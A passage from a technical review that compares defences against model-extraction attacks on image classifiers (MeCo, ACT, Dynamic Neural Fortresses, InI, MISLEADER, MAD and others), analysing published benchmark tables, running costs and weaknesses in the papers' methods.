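The distribution $\mu$ represents the pictures that honest customers might send, perhaps taken with a different camera, and $\beta$ limits how far these pictures may differ from the training pictures. The last constraint keeps the probabilities for such pictures nearly unchanged.

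Nobody can search through all possible distributions, so the algorithm approximates the worst one for each batch of training pictures:

1. It shifts the pictures in the direction that raises the victim's loss. Similar pictures share their directions, and an extra term keeps the pictures from bunching together. Two such steps worked best.
2. It adds the random changes from $h$.
3. It updates the victim and $h$ to reduce the loss on the result, plus a penalty for changing the probabilities.

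The robust training kept the victim's accuracy 5.3 to 5.6 points higher than in a version without it. On ordinary test images, the probabilities changed by a total of only 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on CIFAR-100. In their comparison, Wang and colleagues allowed output perturbations to change the probabilities by 1.0.

MeCo's training does not involve unfamiliar pictures. It preserves the answers near the training data and relies on the victim being less stable elsewhere. Neither term of the loss rewards a large change to the picture, so the $h$ that minimises the loss would add nothing. Presumably $h$ starts with random parameters and training never shrinks its output to zero, but it's unclear how much of the protection depends on this.

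#### Does it work against real pictures?

Wang and colleagues designed MeCo for data-free attacks, many of which estimate gradients by comparing the answers to two nearly identical queries. Random changes are very effective against this kind of estimation. If the two queries differ by 0.001 and the noise shifts the attacker's loss by 0.01, the estimated slope is off by 10. A KnockoffNets attacker doesn't estimate gradients from the victim's answers, so MeCo can hinder that attack only if the answers themselves are wrong.

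Wang and colleagues report that MeCo did better than earlier defences in their own tests against KnockoffNets and JBDA. They also found that it was less effective on queries closer to the victim's training data, because its training keeps the changes small for those queries. A later test by Luan and colleagues was less favourable, with MeCo lowering the accuracy of a soft-label KnockoffNets clone on the bird task by only about four points.

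### ACT

Wang, Wu and Huang (2024), in *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*, keep the random change to the picture but explicitly train it to alter the answers for unfamiliar queries. They call the change a *watermark*, but unlike the watermarks that prove theft, it is meant to spoil the clone.

Their defence, ACT, starts with a finished victim model and fine-tunes it, together with a small network that produces a watermark $w$ for each picture. The objective is

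$$\max\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\log V_s(x+w)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x)\,\|\,V(x+w)\big)\big]$$

The first term keeps the victim accurate on watermarked pictures of birds. The second rewards watermarks that change the victim's answers to unfamiliar pictures as much as possible.

If a watermark changes the answer for a house sparrow from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.88, 0.08, 0.04), the divergence is 0.002 and the customer won't notice. If it changes the answer for a teapot from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the divergence is 0.68 and the rival records the wrong species as the victim model's top prediction.

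The watermark is random, so the same picture gets a slightly different one each time. The training includes a term that pushes different samples apart to keep the watermarks varied. To answer a query, the service runs only the small network and then the victim. The small network has less than 1% of the victim's parameters.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on customers whose pictures differ somewhat from the training data. They trained the victim on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 pictures with shrunken ImageNet photographs, and report only a slight effect. They also report that ACT beat the other defences against KnockoffNets and JBDA by more than six points in many cases.

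#### Why randomness alone doesn't protect the model

Wang and colleagues prove that a clone trained with cross-entropy does best by returning the average of the victim's answers over all possible watermarks. As with random perturbations, the attacker can train such a clone without repeating any queries. The watermarks therefore help only if the average answer is wrong.

According to the main theorem, a larger change in the answers for unfamiliar pictures guarantees a worse clone. However, the proof uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, and a small example shows that the step fails. Suppose there are two species, the victim's original answer for a teapot is (0.5, 0.5), and two equally likely watermarks change it to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both changes are large, with a divergence of 0.51, but the two changed answers average to the original, so the best clone recovers it in full.

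ACT can still work in practice if its watermarks tend to push the answers for a given picture in one direction. The objective doesn't reward this, and the term that keeps the watermarks varied may even make it less likely. The divergence between the original answer and the *average* watermarked answer would better represent the defender's goal.

Even if the proof were correct, the theorem's bound would be of limited use. It subtracts four times the largest possible loss, multiplied by a measure of how much the attacker's pictures differ from the training data. The guarantee therefore weakens as queries become more unfamiliar, and ACT is designed for unfamiliar queries.

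The experiments are more reassuring than the theory. The strongest attacker in the experiments knows how ACT works, trains ten models with it on subsets of ImageNet, and uses the average of their watermarks to imitate the victim's. In a data-free attack on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of three clones by 5 to 9 points, but they remained 16 to 35 points below clones of the undefended model.

A related defence perturbs the victim's weights instead of its inputs. In *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, Wang et al. (2024) train these perturbations to have a large effect on simulated unfamiliar data and a small effect on the training data.

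### Dynamic Neural Fortresses

A network usually processes every picture through all its layers. An *early-exit network* has extra classifiers after some of its earlier layers, and it can stop processing a picture as soon as one of them is confident enough. These exits are usually meant to save computation on easy pictures. Dynamic Neural Fortresses (DNF), a defence by Luan and colleagues, uses them to treat familiar and unfamiliar pictures differently.

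The company freezes the parameters of the trained victim model. For a typical image classifier, it then adds four small exit classifiers of one or two layers each, making five exits with the original output. The four added exits have confidence thresholds of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. If the top probability at an exit reaches its threshold, the service returns that exit's answer and stops. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit, and the last exit answers any image that reaches it.

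Here is how two invented queries might travel through a bird classifier:

- A photograph of a house sparrow gets a top probability of 0.48 at the first exit, which is below 0.90, so it continues. At the second exit it gets 0.81, which is below 0.92. At the third exit, "house sparrow" gets 0.97, which is above 0.94, and the customer receives this answer.
- A teapot gets 0.93 for "tree sparrow" at the first exit and leaves immediately. The rival receives a confident answer that rests on little more than edges and colours, because the deeper layers never process the picture.

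#### The opposite losses

To get this behaviour, Luan and colleagues train the exits with one loss for familiar pictures and its exact opposite for unfamiliar ones. For exit $i$, let $Z_i$ be the features that the exit uses, $X$ the picture, $Y$ its label, $I$ the mutual information and $H_i$ the entropy of the exit's answer. Then

$$\ell_i^{\text{familiar}} = I(X;Z_i) - I(Z_i;Y) + \alpha\,k_i H_i, \qquad \ell_i^{\text{unfamiliar}} = -\,\big[I(X;Z_i) - I(Z_i;Y) + \alpha\,k_i H_i\big]$$

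where $k_i$ is $+1$ for the last exit and $-1$ for all the others.

For familiar pictures, the mutual-information terms favour features that carry a lot of information about the species and little about irrelevant details, such as the background. The entropy term makes predictions less confident at the early exits and more confident at the last one, so pictures of birds should pass through more of the network before exiting.

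For unfamiliar pictures, the training goals are reversed. The features should keep irrelevant details and contain little information about the label, the early exits should be confident, and the last exit should spread probability evenly across the labels. A teapot has no correct species, so Luan and colleagues use the first exit's prediction as its label. Training then moves probability away from that label and, at the early exits, concentrates it on another one.

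The mutual information is too hard to compute, so the training approximates it. It replaces $I(Z_i;Y)$ with the probability that an exit gives to the label, and $I(X;Z_i)$ with the divergence between the features' distribution and a standard normal distribution. The features are partly random, so the same picture may get different answers or leave at different exits. The loss for unfamiliar pictures has no lower limit, because an exit can always give the label less probability. Luan and colleagues train for only ten passes with a low learning rate, which presumably keeps the loss from falling too far.

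#### Where do the queries really leave?

Luan and colleagues counted the exits for familiar pictures and for the queries of an attacker with a generator:

| Exit | Familiar pictures (%) | Attack queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.41 | 54.90 |
| 2 | 33.78 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 52.91 | 9.10 |
| 4 | 6.39 | 26.32 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 8.84 |

More than half of the attack queries left at the first exit, as intended, while more than half of the familiar pictures left at the third. But 35% of the attack queries reached the last two exits, compared with only 8% of the familiar pictures, so the table poorly fits the rule that familiar pictures leave late and unfamiliar ones leave early. The average exit number was 2.6 for familiar pictures and 2.3 for attack queries, so the two groups differ much more in spread than in average depth.

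The familiar pictures probably exit early because the entropy term has little influence. Its weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, while the term that rewards the correct class has a weight of 1. With ten classes, and considered alone, these two terms balance when an early exit gives the correct class a probability of about 99.96%, well above every threshold. A picture of a bird therefore exits as soon as the features are good enough to recognise it.

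Luan and colleagues suggest that the attack queries that leave late are hard for the victim to classify, and that they may be poor training material because they differ a lot from the training data. They also point out that the loss makes the late answers less informative. They don't train a clone on the late answers alone, which would test this most directly.

The table describes generated queries. Photographs from a surrogate dataset have real edges, textures and objects, so they may well leave at other exits.

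#### Speed, and a possible leak

DNF makes the service faster because few queries pass through the whole network. On CIFAR-10, a test that took 10.1 seconds without a defence took 6.4 seconds with DNF for familiar pictures and 5.4 seconds for attack queries. With DNF, the victim model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 2.0 points on CIFAR-100.

A rival might also identify many of the first exit's answers by how quickly they arrive, and discard them. The probabilities would help too, since any answer with a top probability below 0.90 must come from the last exit. Luan and colleagues write that an attacker can't tell which exit answered a query, but the adaptive attackers in their tests don't try to find out. Those attackers copied DNF's entropy loss, and in one case its exits, and gained 4 to 5 points on CIFAR-10. The company could make all answers take equally long by holding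 each one until a full pass through the network would have finished. This would keep the saving in computation but lose the faster responses. Even without this delay, it isn't clear that the answers left after discarding the first exit's would be good enough to train a better clone.

DNF's second purpose is to hide the victim's architecture. Luan and colleagues tested an existing attack that estimates the width of a network's last hidden layer from the network's answers. The attack returned 137, while the exits had widths of 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160. They count this as the attack's failure, although 137 is close to 140.

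The exact thresholds don't seem to matter much. When every exit used the same threshold of 0.90, 0.91 or 0.95, clones from a data-free attack on CIFAR-10 were 3 to 5 points more accurate than with the default thresholds, compared with 33 points for clones of the undefended model.

### What does the company need for training?

The four defences differ most in what they require before deployment.

| Defence | What the company trains | Unfamiliar pictures used in training | Extra work per query |
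|---|---|---|---|
| InI | the whole victim, with a stand-in clone | a public dataset from another task | none |
| MeCo | the whole victim and a small network | none | the small network |
| ACT | a finished victim (fine-tuning only) and a small network | images from generators with random parameters | the small network |
| DNF | small exits on a frozen victim | images from a trained generator, or a public dataset | none, and usually less than before |

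Training with MeCo takes about 1.3 times as much computation as training without it, and ACT's fine-tuning takes 87% less than MeCo's training. DNF took about a minute on CIFAR-10 and up to about seven hours for a large vision transformer. ACT and DNF are therefore much easier than InI or MeCo to adopt for a company that already has a trained model.

InI, ACT and DNF all need a stand-in for the attacker's pictures. ACT repeatedly draws new random parameters for its image generator, on the theory that each set produces a different kind of image and that many kinds cover more of what an attacker might send. The company doesn't have to choose a dataset, but untrained generators are unlikely to produce realistic images. DNF's generator has learned from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, so its images should be more realistic. MISLEADER, by Cheng and colleagues, needs only the company's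 own pictures.

About three quarters of DNF's protection against a data-free attack on CIFAR-10 came from training on unfamiliar pictures. The clone reached 87.4% accuracy without any defence, 78.9% with DNF but without its loss for unfamiliar data, and 52.9% with the full version of DNF.

#### What if the attacker's pictures are different?

Of these groups, only Luan and colleagues report a direct test of this question. Their victim classified pictures into 200 ImageNet categories, and the attacker sent 10,000 pictures of everyday objects from Caltech256. The researchers trained DNF three times, each time with a different set of unfamiliar pictures. The table gives clone accuracy in per cent.

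| Unfamiliar pictures in DNF's training | Soft-label clone | Hard-label clone |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.35 | 63.57 |
| Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 56.03 | 48.95 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 55.51 | 48.73 |
| Generated images | 59.71 | 49.98 |

Images of house numbers look nothing like the attacker's pictures, but they worked as well as images of indoor scenes. The generated images were about four points worse against the soft-label clone and about as good against the hard-label one, with standard deviations of one to two points throughout. The company apparently doesn't need to guess the attacker's pictures very accurately. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one victim and one surrogate dataset.

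The distance between the attacker's pictures and the victim's own training data may matter more. Guo and colleagues' results allow a comparison, although they didn't design the experiments for it. They used the same unfamiliar pictures, handwritten Japanese characters, to protect a digit classifier and a clothing classifier. The attacker sent handwritten letters to the digit classifier and a mixture of letters and digits to the clothing classifier. InI lowered the soft-label clone's accuracy by 10 points for digits and by 51 points for clothing. Letters look a lot like digits and nothing like clothes, so the digit classifier was far less able to answer them badly without also giving its customers worse answers.

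There is little independent evidence on any of this. Zhenyi Wang worked on MeCo, ACT and DNF, and the three papers report identical results for the undefended model and the older defences in their main data-free tests on CIFAR-10. Their rankings are therefore not three separate confirmations.

These defences also give the company less control after deployment than a detector does. If honest birdwatchers start sending pictures from a new kind of camera and get poor answers, a company with a detector can adjust its threshold the same day. DNF at least has thresholds to adjust, but with InI the company would have to retrain the victim model.

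## Which defences work best against a surrogate dataset?

Most papers on defences include a KnockoffNets test, but few test the same defences or query with the same images. The papers that introduced DNF, InI and MISLEADER each compare several defences directly, and in each the new defence performed best.

### Birds and ImageNet categories

The most detailed comparison, by Luan and colleagues, uses the bird classifier. The attacker sends it 23,000 randomly chosen Caltech256 pictures, and the victim and clone both use ResNet-50. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five runs. GRAD is gradient redirection, and the last column shows the result for whichever clone is better for the attacker. The standard deviations of the clones' accuracy are at most 1.6 points.

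| Defence | Victim | Soft-label clone | Hard-label clone | Better clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.18 | 55.49 | 31.29 | 55.49 |
| Hard labels only | 81.18 | – | 31.29 | 31.29 |
| Random perturbation | 80.58 | 39.77 | 30.89 | 39.77 |
| MAD | 80.20 | 24.94 | 30.69 | 30.69 |
| GRAD | 80.23 | 24.32 | 31.23 | 31.23 |
| MeCo | 79.42 | 51.32 | 29.42 | 51.32 |
| DNF | 80.13 | 15.32 | 16.01 | 16.01 |

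For this bird classifier, MAD and GRAD protect no better than returning hard labels, which takes no extra computation. An attacker who ignores the probabilities gets almost the same clone against either defence as against an undefended victim that returns hard labels. Against soft-label clones, MAD and GRAD are about three quarters as effective as DNF. DNF also halves the accuracy of the hard-label clone, so its lead over MAD grows from 10 points to 15 when each defence is judged by the attacker's more accurate clone.

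MeCo lowered the victim model's accuracy the most and was the least effective at protecting the model. The other defences lowered the victim's accuracy by about one point or less, so differences in accuracy loss don't explain the ranking.

DNF again did best with ResNet-34 and VGG-19 clones, leaving the attacker with 10.91% and 12.98% respectively. Judged by the better clone, MAD and GRAD beat random perturbation by at most two points, so their calculations made little difference for these two clones.

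The second victim, a Swin Transformer, sorts pictures into 200 ImageNet categories. The attacker again uses Caltech256, but with 10,000 queries. ViT-Large usually did best of the four clone architectures tested, and its results were as follows.

| Defence | Victim | Soft-label clone | Hard-label clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.55 | 73.35 | 63.57 |
| Random perturbation | 91.37 | 69.69 | 63.18 |
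| MAD | 91.24 | 65.53 | 63.09 |
| GRAD | 91.28 | 65.32 | 63.21 |
| MeCo | 90.69 | 69.93 | 63.31 |
| DNF | 91.50 | 56.03 | 48.95 |

Here the soft-label clone is better in every row. An undefended victim that returns only hard labels limits the clone to 63.57%, which beats every defence in the table except DNF. Combining DNF with hard labels lowers the clone to 48.95%.

DNF lowered the better clone's accuracy by 17 points here, compared with 39 on the bird data. One likely reason is that many Caltech256 objects also appear in ImageNet, so the attacker's pictures are closer to this victim's training data. The DNF figures come from the version trained on indoor scenes, but even the weaker version, trained on generated images, beat every other defence in the table.

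#### Does choosing the queries help against DNF?

Luan and colleagues also tested ActiveThief's uncertainty sampling, in which the attacker sends the pictures that the current clone classifies with the least confidence. Without a defence, the bird clone's accuracy rose from 55.49% to 57.85%. With DNF, it rose from 15.32% to 17.01%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 2.18 points. This fits the earlier finding that choosing queries usually adds only a few points. The test didn't include the other defences, so it doesn't show whether they would work as well.

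An attacker could also sort DNF's answers by speed or confidence, which Luan and colleagues didn't test. Doing so may reduce DNF's lead on the bird dataset.

### Are the hard labels really what an attacker would get?

The comparison above assumes that the hard labels are the top classes of the altered answers, but Luan and colleagues don't say whether they are. If the hard-label clones instead learned from the victim's original answers, the MAD and GRAD rows would only show results with the defence switched off.

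The data-free tests used a stated perturbation budget of 1.0. If the bird tests used the same budget, MAD's shortcut would move 0.5 of the probability to whichever species most changes the direction of the clone's training step. For example, the answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) could become (0.31, 0.09, 0.60). The chosen species would always end up with at least half of the probability, making it the top class. GRAD's rule has the same effect. Honest customers would then get the wrong bird for most pictures, yet the victims defended by MAD and GRAD were still about 80% accurate.

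So the defences either made much smaller changes or kept the top class the same. Figures from Wang and colleagues, who proposed MeCo, suggest the second explanation. In their CIFAR-10 test, MAD changed the answers by an average of 1.0, the full budget, but the victim's accuracy fell only from 94.91% to 94.58%, which is hardly possible unless the top class nearly always stays the same.

If the bird test used the same version of MAD, the original and altered answers have the same top class, so both give the same hard labels and the attacker can recover the undefended hard-label result. This seems the most likely reading, but a statement in the paper or the experiment's code would be stronger evidence than this inference.

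### Digits, clothing and CIFAR

Guo and colleagues compared InI with MAD, Adaptive Misinformation and EDM, using 50,000 queries per attack and a ResNet-18 victim. They adjusted MAD and Adaptive Misinformation so that all the defended victims had similar accuracy, at most 1.6 points below the undefended victim's. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the soft-label clone, then that of the hard-label clone.

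| Defence | Digits, queried with letters | Clothing, queried with letters and digits | CIFAR-10, queried with CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, queried with CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.39 / 98.84 | 71.58 / 57.95 | 79.55 / 69.60 | 50.89 / 27.44 |
| MAD | 99.31 / 99.05 | 68.84 / 44.61 | 70.31 / 65.07 | 37.36 / 18.58 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 98.58 / 97.14 | 20.77 / 14.23 | 75.32 / 63.08 | 24.07 / 15.99 |
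| EDM | 98.90 / 97.44 | 21.42 / 15.90 | 72.30 / 62.31 | 43.78 / 20.52 |
| InI | 89.02 / 95.90 | 20.12 / 10.82 | 69.54 / 60.33 | 9.71 / 22.01 |
| InI with Adaptive Misinformation | 88.22 / 94.12 | 15.01 / 10.27 | 65.80 / 58.35 | 9.36 / 12.47 |

InI on its own beats the three older defences on all four datasets when each defence is judged by the better clone made against it, but its lead is small. The clone's accuracy is 2.7 points lower than with the next best defence on digits, 0.7 on clothing, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. The paper reports no standard deviations, so some of these leads could be noise.

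In the CIFAR-100 column, InI's result depends heavily on which labels the attacker uses, and a test with only soft labels would have made the defence look almost completely successful. With soft labels, InI's clone reaches only 9.71%, 14 points less than the clone against Adaptive Misinformation. An attacker who discards the probabilities and trains on hard labels more than doubles that, to 22.01%. Guo and colleagues note that InI does poorly in this case. The gap was even larger on CIFAR-10 when they used VGG-16 networks, where the soft-label clone scored 15.17% and the hard-label clone 66.36%.

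Returning only hard labels is again competitive. On CIFAR-10, it leaves the attacker with 69.60%, about the same as InI with probabilities. On CIFAR-100, it beats both MAD and EDM with probabilities. On clothing, it beats MAD with probabilities but does much worse than Adaptive Misinformation, EDM and InI, which all exploit how little letters and digits resemble clothes.

For a service that returns only hard labels, the second figure in each cell applies. By that measure, InI is the best single defence on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, but the worst of the four on CIFAR-100. Adding Adaptive Misinformation to InI improves the result in all four columns, and Guo and colleagues report that the victim's accuracy doesn't change. They loaded InI's parameters into the existing defence without retraining, so training the two jointly might work better still.

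MAD's results here differ from those in the bird test. It lowered the hard-label clone's accuracy by 13 points on clothing, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100, so this version must change the top class in some of the model's answers. The model is less confident on the attacker's pictures than on ordinary ones, which makes their top classes easier to change.

These results also conflict with two entries in a *D-ADD* table that sorts defences by whether they apply to services that return hard labels. The table lists Adaptive Misinformation as not applicable, although that defence cut the accuracy of the hard-label clothing clone from 57.95% to 14.23%. It lists MeCo as applicable, although MeCo lowered the accuracy of the hard-label bird clone by less than two points. The bird results agree with the more general claim in *D-ADD* that an attacker can undo accuracy-preserving changes by keeping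 the top class.

### MISLEADER

Cheng and colleagues compare MISLEADER with EDM, alone and combined with MeCo or ACT. The figures are clone accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.18 | 85.39 | 53.04 |
| EDM | 51.34 | 68.50 | 41.16 |
| EDM with MeCo | 46.19 | 59.18 | 35.71 |
| EDM with ACT | 45.78 | 60.21 | 34.67 |
| MISLEADER | 40.35 | 54.85 | 28.76 |

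Cheng and colleagues don't name the surrogate datasets, the query budget or the type of label. However, all six figures in the first two rows match, to the second decimal, the soft-label results that Kariyappa and colleagues published for EDM in 2021, so Cheng and colleagues probably took these rows from that paper. If so, the attacker queried the digit model with clothing images, the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images, and the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images, using up to 50,000 queries.

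MISLEADER may not have faced the same attack. Cheng and colleagues describe the attacker's data as similar to the victim's training data, and pictures of clothing are not similar to digits. Even if the queries were the same, a different victim network or clone training method could explain part of the 14-point gap between EDM and MISLEADER on CIFAR-10.

They also claim a lead of at least 5% over every other defence. In percentage points, the lead over the best competitor is 5.4 on digits, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100, so the claim fails on CIFAR-10. As a share of the competitor's clone accuracy, the lead is 12%, 7% and 17%, so the claim holds on all three. Unlike their data-free results, the table gives no standard deviations and leaves out MAD, GRAD and DNF.

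If the conditions did match the older paper's, MISLEADER's advantage over simpler measures is modest. EDM with hard labels held clone accuracy to 41.25% on digits, 54.98% on CIFAR-10 and 24.69% on CIFAR-100. It defended about as well as MISLEADER on the first two and better on the third. On CIFAR-100, clone accuracy was only 28.50% even against an undefended victim that returned hard labels.

MISLEADER's victim model is more accurate than the undefended one, with 95.46% against 94.91% on CIFAR-10 and 78.15% against 76.71% on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to distillation with an ensemble. A company could presumably get much of the same gain from an ordinary ensemble without any defence, so the gain doesn't show that the protection itself leaves accuracy intact.

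### How much do they slow the service down?

The defences differ far more in running time than in clone accuracy. Luan and colleagues timed each one on the same test.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.12 | 10.96 |
| MAD | 382.49 | 1,926.88 |
| GRAD | 183.47 | 543.49 |
| MeCo | 10.36 | 11.17 |
| DNF, familiar pictures | 6.42 | 6.89 |
| DNF, attack queries | 5.41 | 5.93 |

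MAD multiplied the running time by 38 on CIFAR-10 and by 176 on CIFAR-100. Its cost grows with the number of classes and, as Guo and colleagues point out, with the size of the batch too. If a forward pass takes time $M_f$, a backward pass $M_b$ and the search for the altered answer $S$, a batch of $B$ pictures with $K$ classes takes

$$M_f + B\,(K M_b + S)$$

The forward pass handles the whole batch at once, but the published code runs the backward passes and searches one after another. A batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images needs 12,800 backward passes. Together with the bird results, this makes MAD hard to recommend to a company that could return hard labels.

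The speed comparison has a weakness, because the table's times for the older defences may come from the MeCo paper. In that paper, Wang and colleagues claimed that MeCo was 17 to 172 times as fast as MAD and GRAD, and the table gives the same range (183.47 / 10.36 = 17.7 and 1,926.88 / 11.17 = 172.5). Wang and colleagues thank Nvidia for an A5000 graphics card, while Luan and colleagues used an A6000. A faster card might explain part of DNF's advantage over the undefended model, but it couldn't explain the far larger gap between DNF and MAD.

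Some defences add computation during training rather than at each query. In Guo and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, ten passes over the training data took 156 seconds for an undefended victim model, 551 for Adaptive Misinformation, 1,354 for EDM and 1,892 for InI. MAD needed no extra training. InI takes 12 times as long to train as an undefended model but adds no computation to queries. That suits a service that trains a model once and answers millions of queries better than a company that retrains every week or has a very large model.

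### Why do the rankings disagree?

#### The attacker's pictures

EDM allows the best comparison of two groups' results, because Kariyappa et al. and Guo et al. both tested it on the same four tasks with 50,000 queries. The table shows the change in the soft-label clone's accuracy, in per cent.

| Victim | Kariyappa and colleagues | Guo and colleagues (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.18 → 51.34 (queried with clothing) | 99.39 → 98.90 (queried with letters) |
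| Clothing | 34.76 → 15.28 (queried with digits) | 71.58 → 21.42 (queried with letters and digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39 → 68.50 (queried with CIFAR-100) | 79.55 → 72.30 (queried with CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04 → 41.16 (queried with CIFAR-10) | 50.89 → 43.78 (queried with CIFAR-10) |

The choice of surrogate dataset alone can determine whether EDM looks like a strong defence or a useless one. On digits, EDM lowered the stolen model's accuracy by 39 points in one paper and by half a point in the other. Both papers trained EDM on the same unrelated images, handwritten Japanese characters, but the surrogate datasets differed. One contained clothing and the other contained letters, which resemble digits far more.

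On the CIFAR tasks, EDM's effect was only about half as large in Guo and colleagues' experiments as in the original paper, even though the attacker used the same images in both. Guo and colleagues trained EDM on Tiny ImageNet, whereas in the original paper it was trained on images very similar to the attacker's, which may partly explain its better result there.

#### The competitor's settings

A defence's results also depend on how the group testing it configures it. Mazeika and colleagues and Luan and colleagues both queried a bird classifier with Caltech256 pictures, and their clones of the undefended model reached similar accuracy, at 58.7% and 55.49%. MAD lowered the victim's accuracy by about one point in both papers, but the soft-label clone reached 44.6% against it in Mazeika's paper and 24.94% in Luan's.

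The most likely reason is again whether MAD can change the top class. Mazeika and colleagues let it do so but capped the loss of accuracy, which allows only moderate changes to each answer. A version that keeps the top class can distort the other probabilities much more at the same utility. It then looks far stronger against a clone trained on soft labels but gives almost no protection against one trained on hard labels. If a table lists only "MAD", readers can't tell which version the researchers ran.

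#### The network

Changing the network architecture can reverse the ranking of two defences, even within one paper. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues found that the better clone reached 24.07% against Adaptive Misinformation and 43.78% against EDM. With VGG-16, the figures were 32.95% and 29.34%. Neither defence is reliably better, and the results give no basis for choosing between them for a third architecture.

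#### The kind of attack

Rankings of defences against data-free attacks, which many recent papers emphasise, can be a very poor guide to how well the defences work against surrogate data. In the data-free CIFAR-10 test that Wang and colleagues report, MeCo lowered the soft-label clone's accuracy by 36 points, while MAD lowered it by 9. When the attacker used real photographs to clone the bird classifier, MeCo lowered the clone's accuracy by 4 points, while MAD lowered it by 31. The two tests differ in task as well as attack, but the reversal makes sense because MeCo's random changes disrupt gradient estimates, which many data-free attacks need but KnockoffNets doesn't use.

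#### Who ran the test

In all these comparisons, the researchers who designed one defence also chose the settings for its competitors. Even in good faith, they may run the others with default settings while carefully tuning their own method, which they know well and have a reason to favour. Reused figures add to the problem, because a table can appear to retest old defences when only the results for the latest one are new.

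Combining the papers still doesn't give a reliable ranking of InI and MISLEADER. Guo and colleagues' table and Cheng and colleagues' both include EDM, so each defence can be compared with it, but EDM itself performs very differently in the two tables. The comparisons also favour different defences on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, the better clone against InI scores 3 points below the clone against EDM, while the clone against MISLEADER scores 14 points below, which favours MISLEADER. On CIFAR-100, the gaps are 22 points for InI and 12 for MISLEADER, which favours InI.

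DNF's bird result is harder to attribute to the choice of settings, because no other defence in that test lowered the hard-label clone's accuracy by more than two points. But the test doesn't include InI, EDM or Adaptive Misinformation, which also treat unfamiliar pictures differently and which lowered the accuracy of hard-label clones in other tests. It also lacks detectors that pool an account's queries, such as HODA and D-ADD. Those could stop the attacker long before the 23,000th picture if the attacker uses one account. The most useful next experiment would test all these defences on the same bird classifier, with the same Caltech256 pictures and the same limit on lost accuracy, and have someone other than their inventors choose the settings.

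## What happens when the attacker holds the same kind of data as the victim?

Many defences rely on a difference between the attacker's data and the victim's, which disappears if both hold, for example, bird photographs. Researchers usually test this case with JBDA, which starts from a few in-distribution pictures and makes altered copies of them. JBDA is a poor approximation of a rival with a large collection, but most of the direct evidence on defences comes from it.

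### JBDA against defended models

Luan and colleagues ran JBDA against a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a VGG network. The table gives mean clone accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Soft-label clone | Hard-label clone | Better clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.63 | 49.88 | 56.63 |
| Hard labels only | – | 49.88 | 49.88 |
| Random perturbation | 48.70 | 49.42 | 49.42 |
| MAD | 42.54 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
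| GRAD | 43.31 | 48.75 | 48.75 |
| MeCo | 50.02 | 48.24 | 50.02 |
| DNF | 40.60 | 44.20 | 44.20 |

DNF did best again, but its soft-label lead over MAD is only 1.9 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.0. The 4.3-point lead on hard labels is more convincing. When the attacker can pick the better clone, only DNF beats plain hard labels by more than 1.4 points.

The undefended bird clone in the surrogate-data test had almost the same accuracy (55.49%), so the two tests are easy to compare. The next table shows how many points each defence took off the clone's accuracy.

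| Defence | Soft labels, birds with surrogate data | Soft labels, CIFAR-10 with JBDA | Hard labels, birds with surrogate data | Hard labels, CIFAR-10 with JBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 15.7 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MAD | 30.6 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| GRAD | 31.2 | 13.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| MeCo | 4.2 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| DNF | 40.2 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

The soft-label reductions, except MeCo's, shrink to about half or less. Some of this is probably due to the task, because the small probabilities carry less information when there are few classes, and CIFAR-10 has 10 classes while the bird dataset has 200.

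Guo and colleagues ran both attacks on the same victims, which makes their comparison cleaner. Their JBDA attacker took 150 pictures from the victim's own training set and augmented them for six rounds. Each cell gives the soft-label clone's accuracy, then the hard-label clone's. The last column repeats the earlier KnockoffNets result for clothing.

| Defence | Digits, JBDA | CIFAR-10, JBDA | Clothing, JBDA | Clothing, KnockoffNets |
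|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.00 / 72.77 | 26.19 / 25.59 | 71.09 / 67.80 | 71.58 / 57.95 |
| MAD | 61.69 / 72.81 | 18.73 / 24.89 | 57.70 / 66.46 | 68.84 / 44.61 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 81.23 / 73.17 | 24.33 / 25.12 | 67.73 / 66.28 | 20.77 / 14.23 |
| EDM | 79.34 / 78.72 | 25.86 / 25.71 | 70.08 / 68.86 | 21.42 / 15.90 |
| InI | 57.94 / 66.19 | 24.16 / 24.14 | 70.81 / 64.99 | 20.12 / 10.82 |

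On clothing, Adaptive Misinformation, EDM and InI each took about 50 points off the soft-label clone when the attacker sent letters and digits. Against 150 pictures of clothes and their altered copies, they took off between 0.3 and 3.4. Guo and colleagues attribute this to JBDA's queries lying close to the victim's data. (They also attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier, but no JBDA clone reached 5%, even without a defence.)

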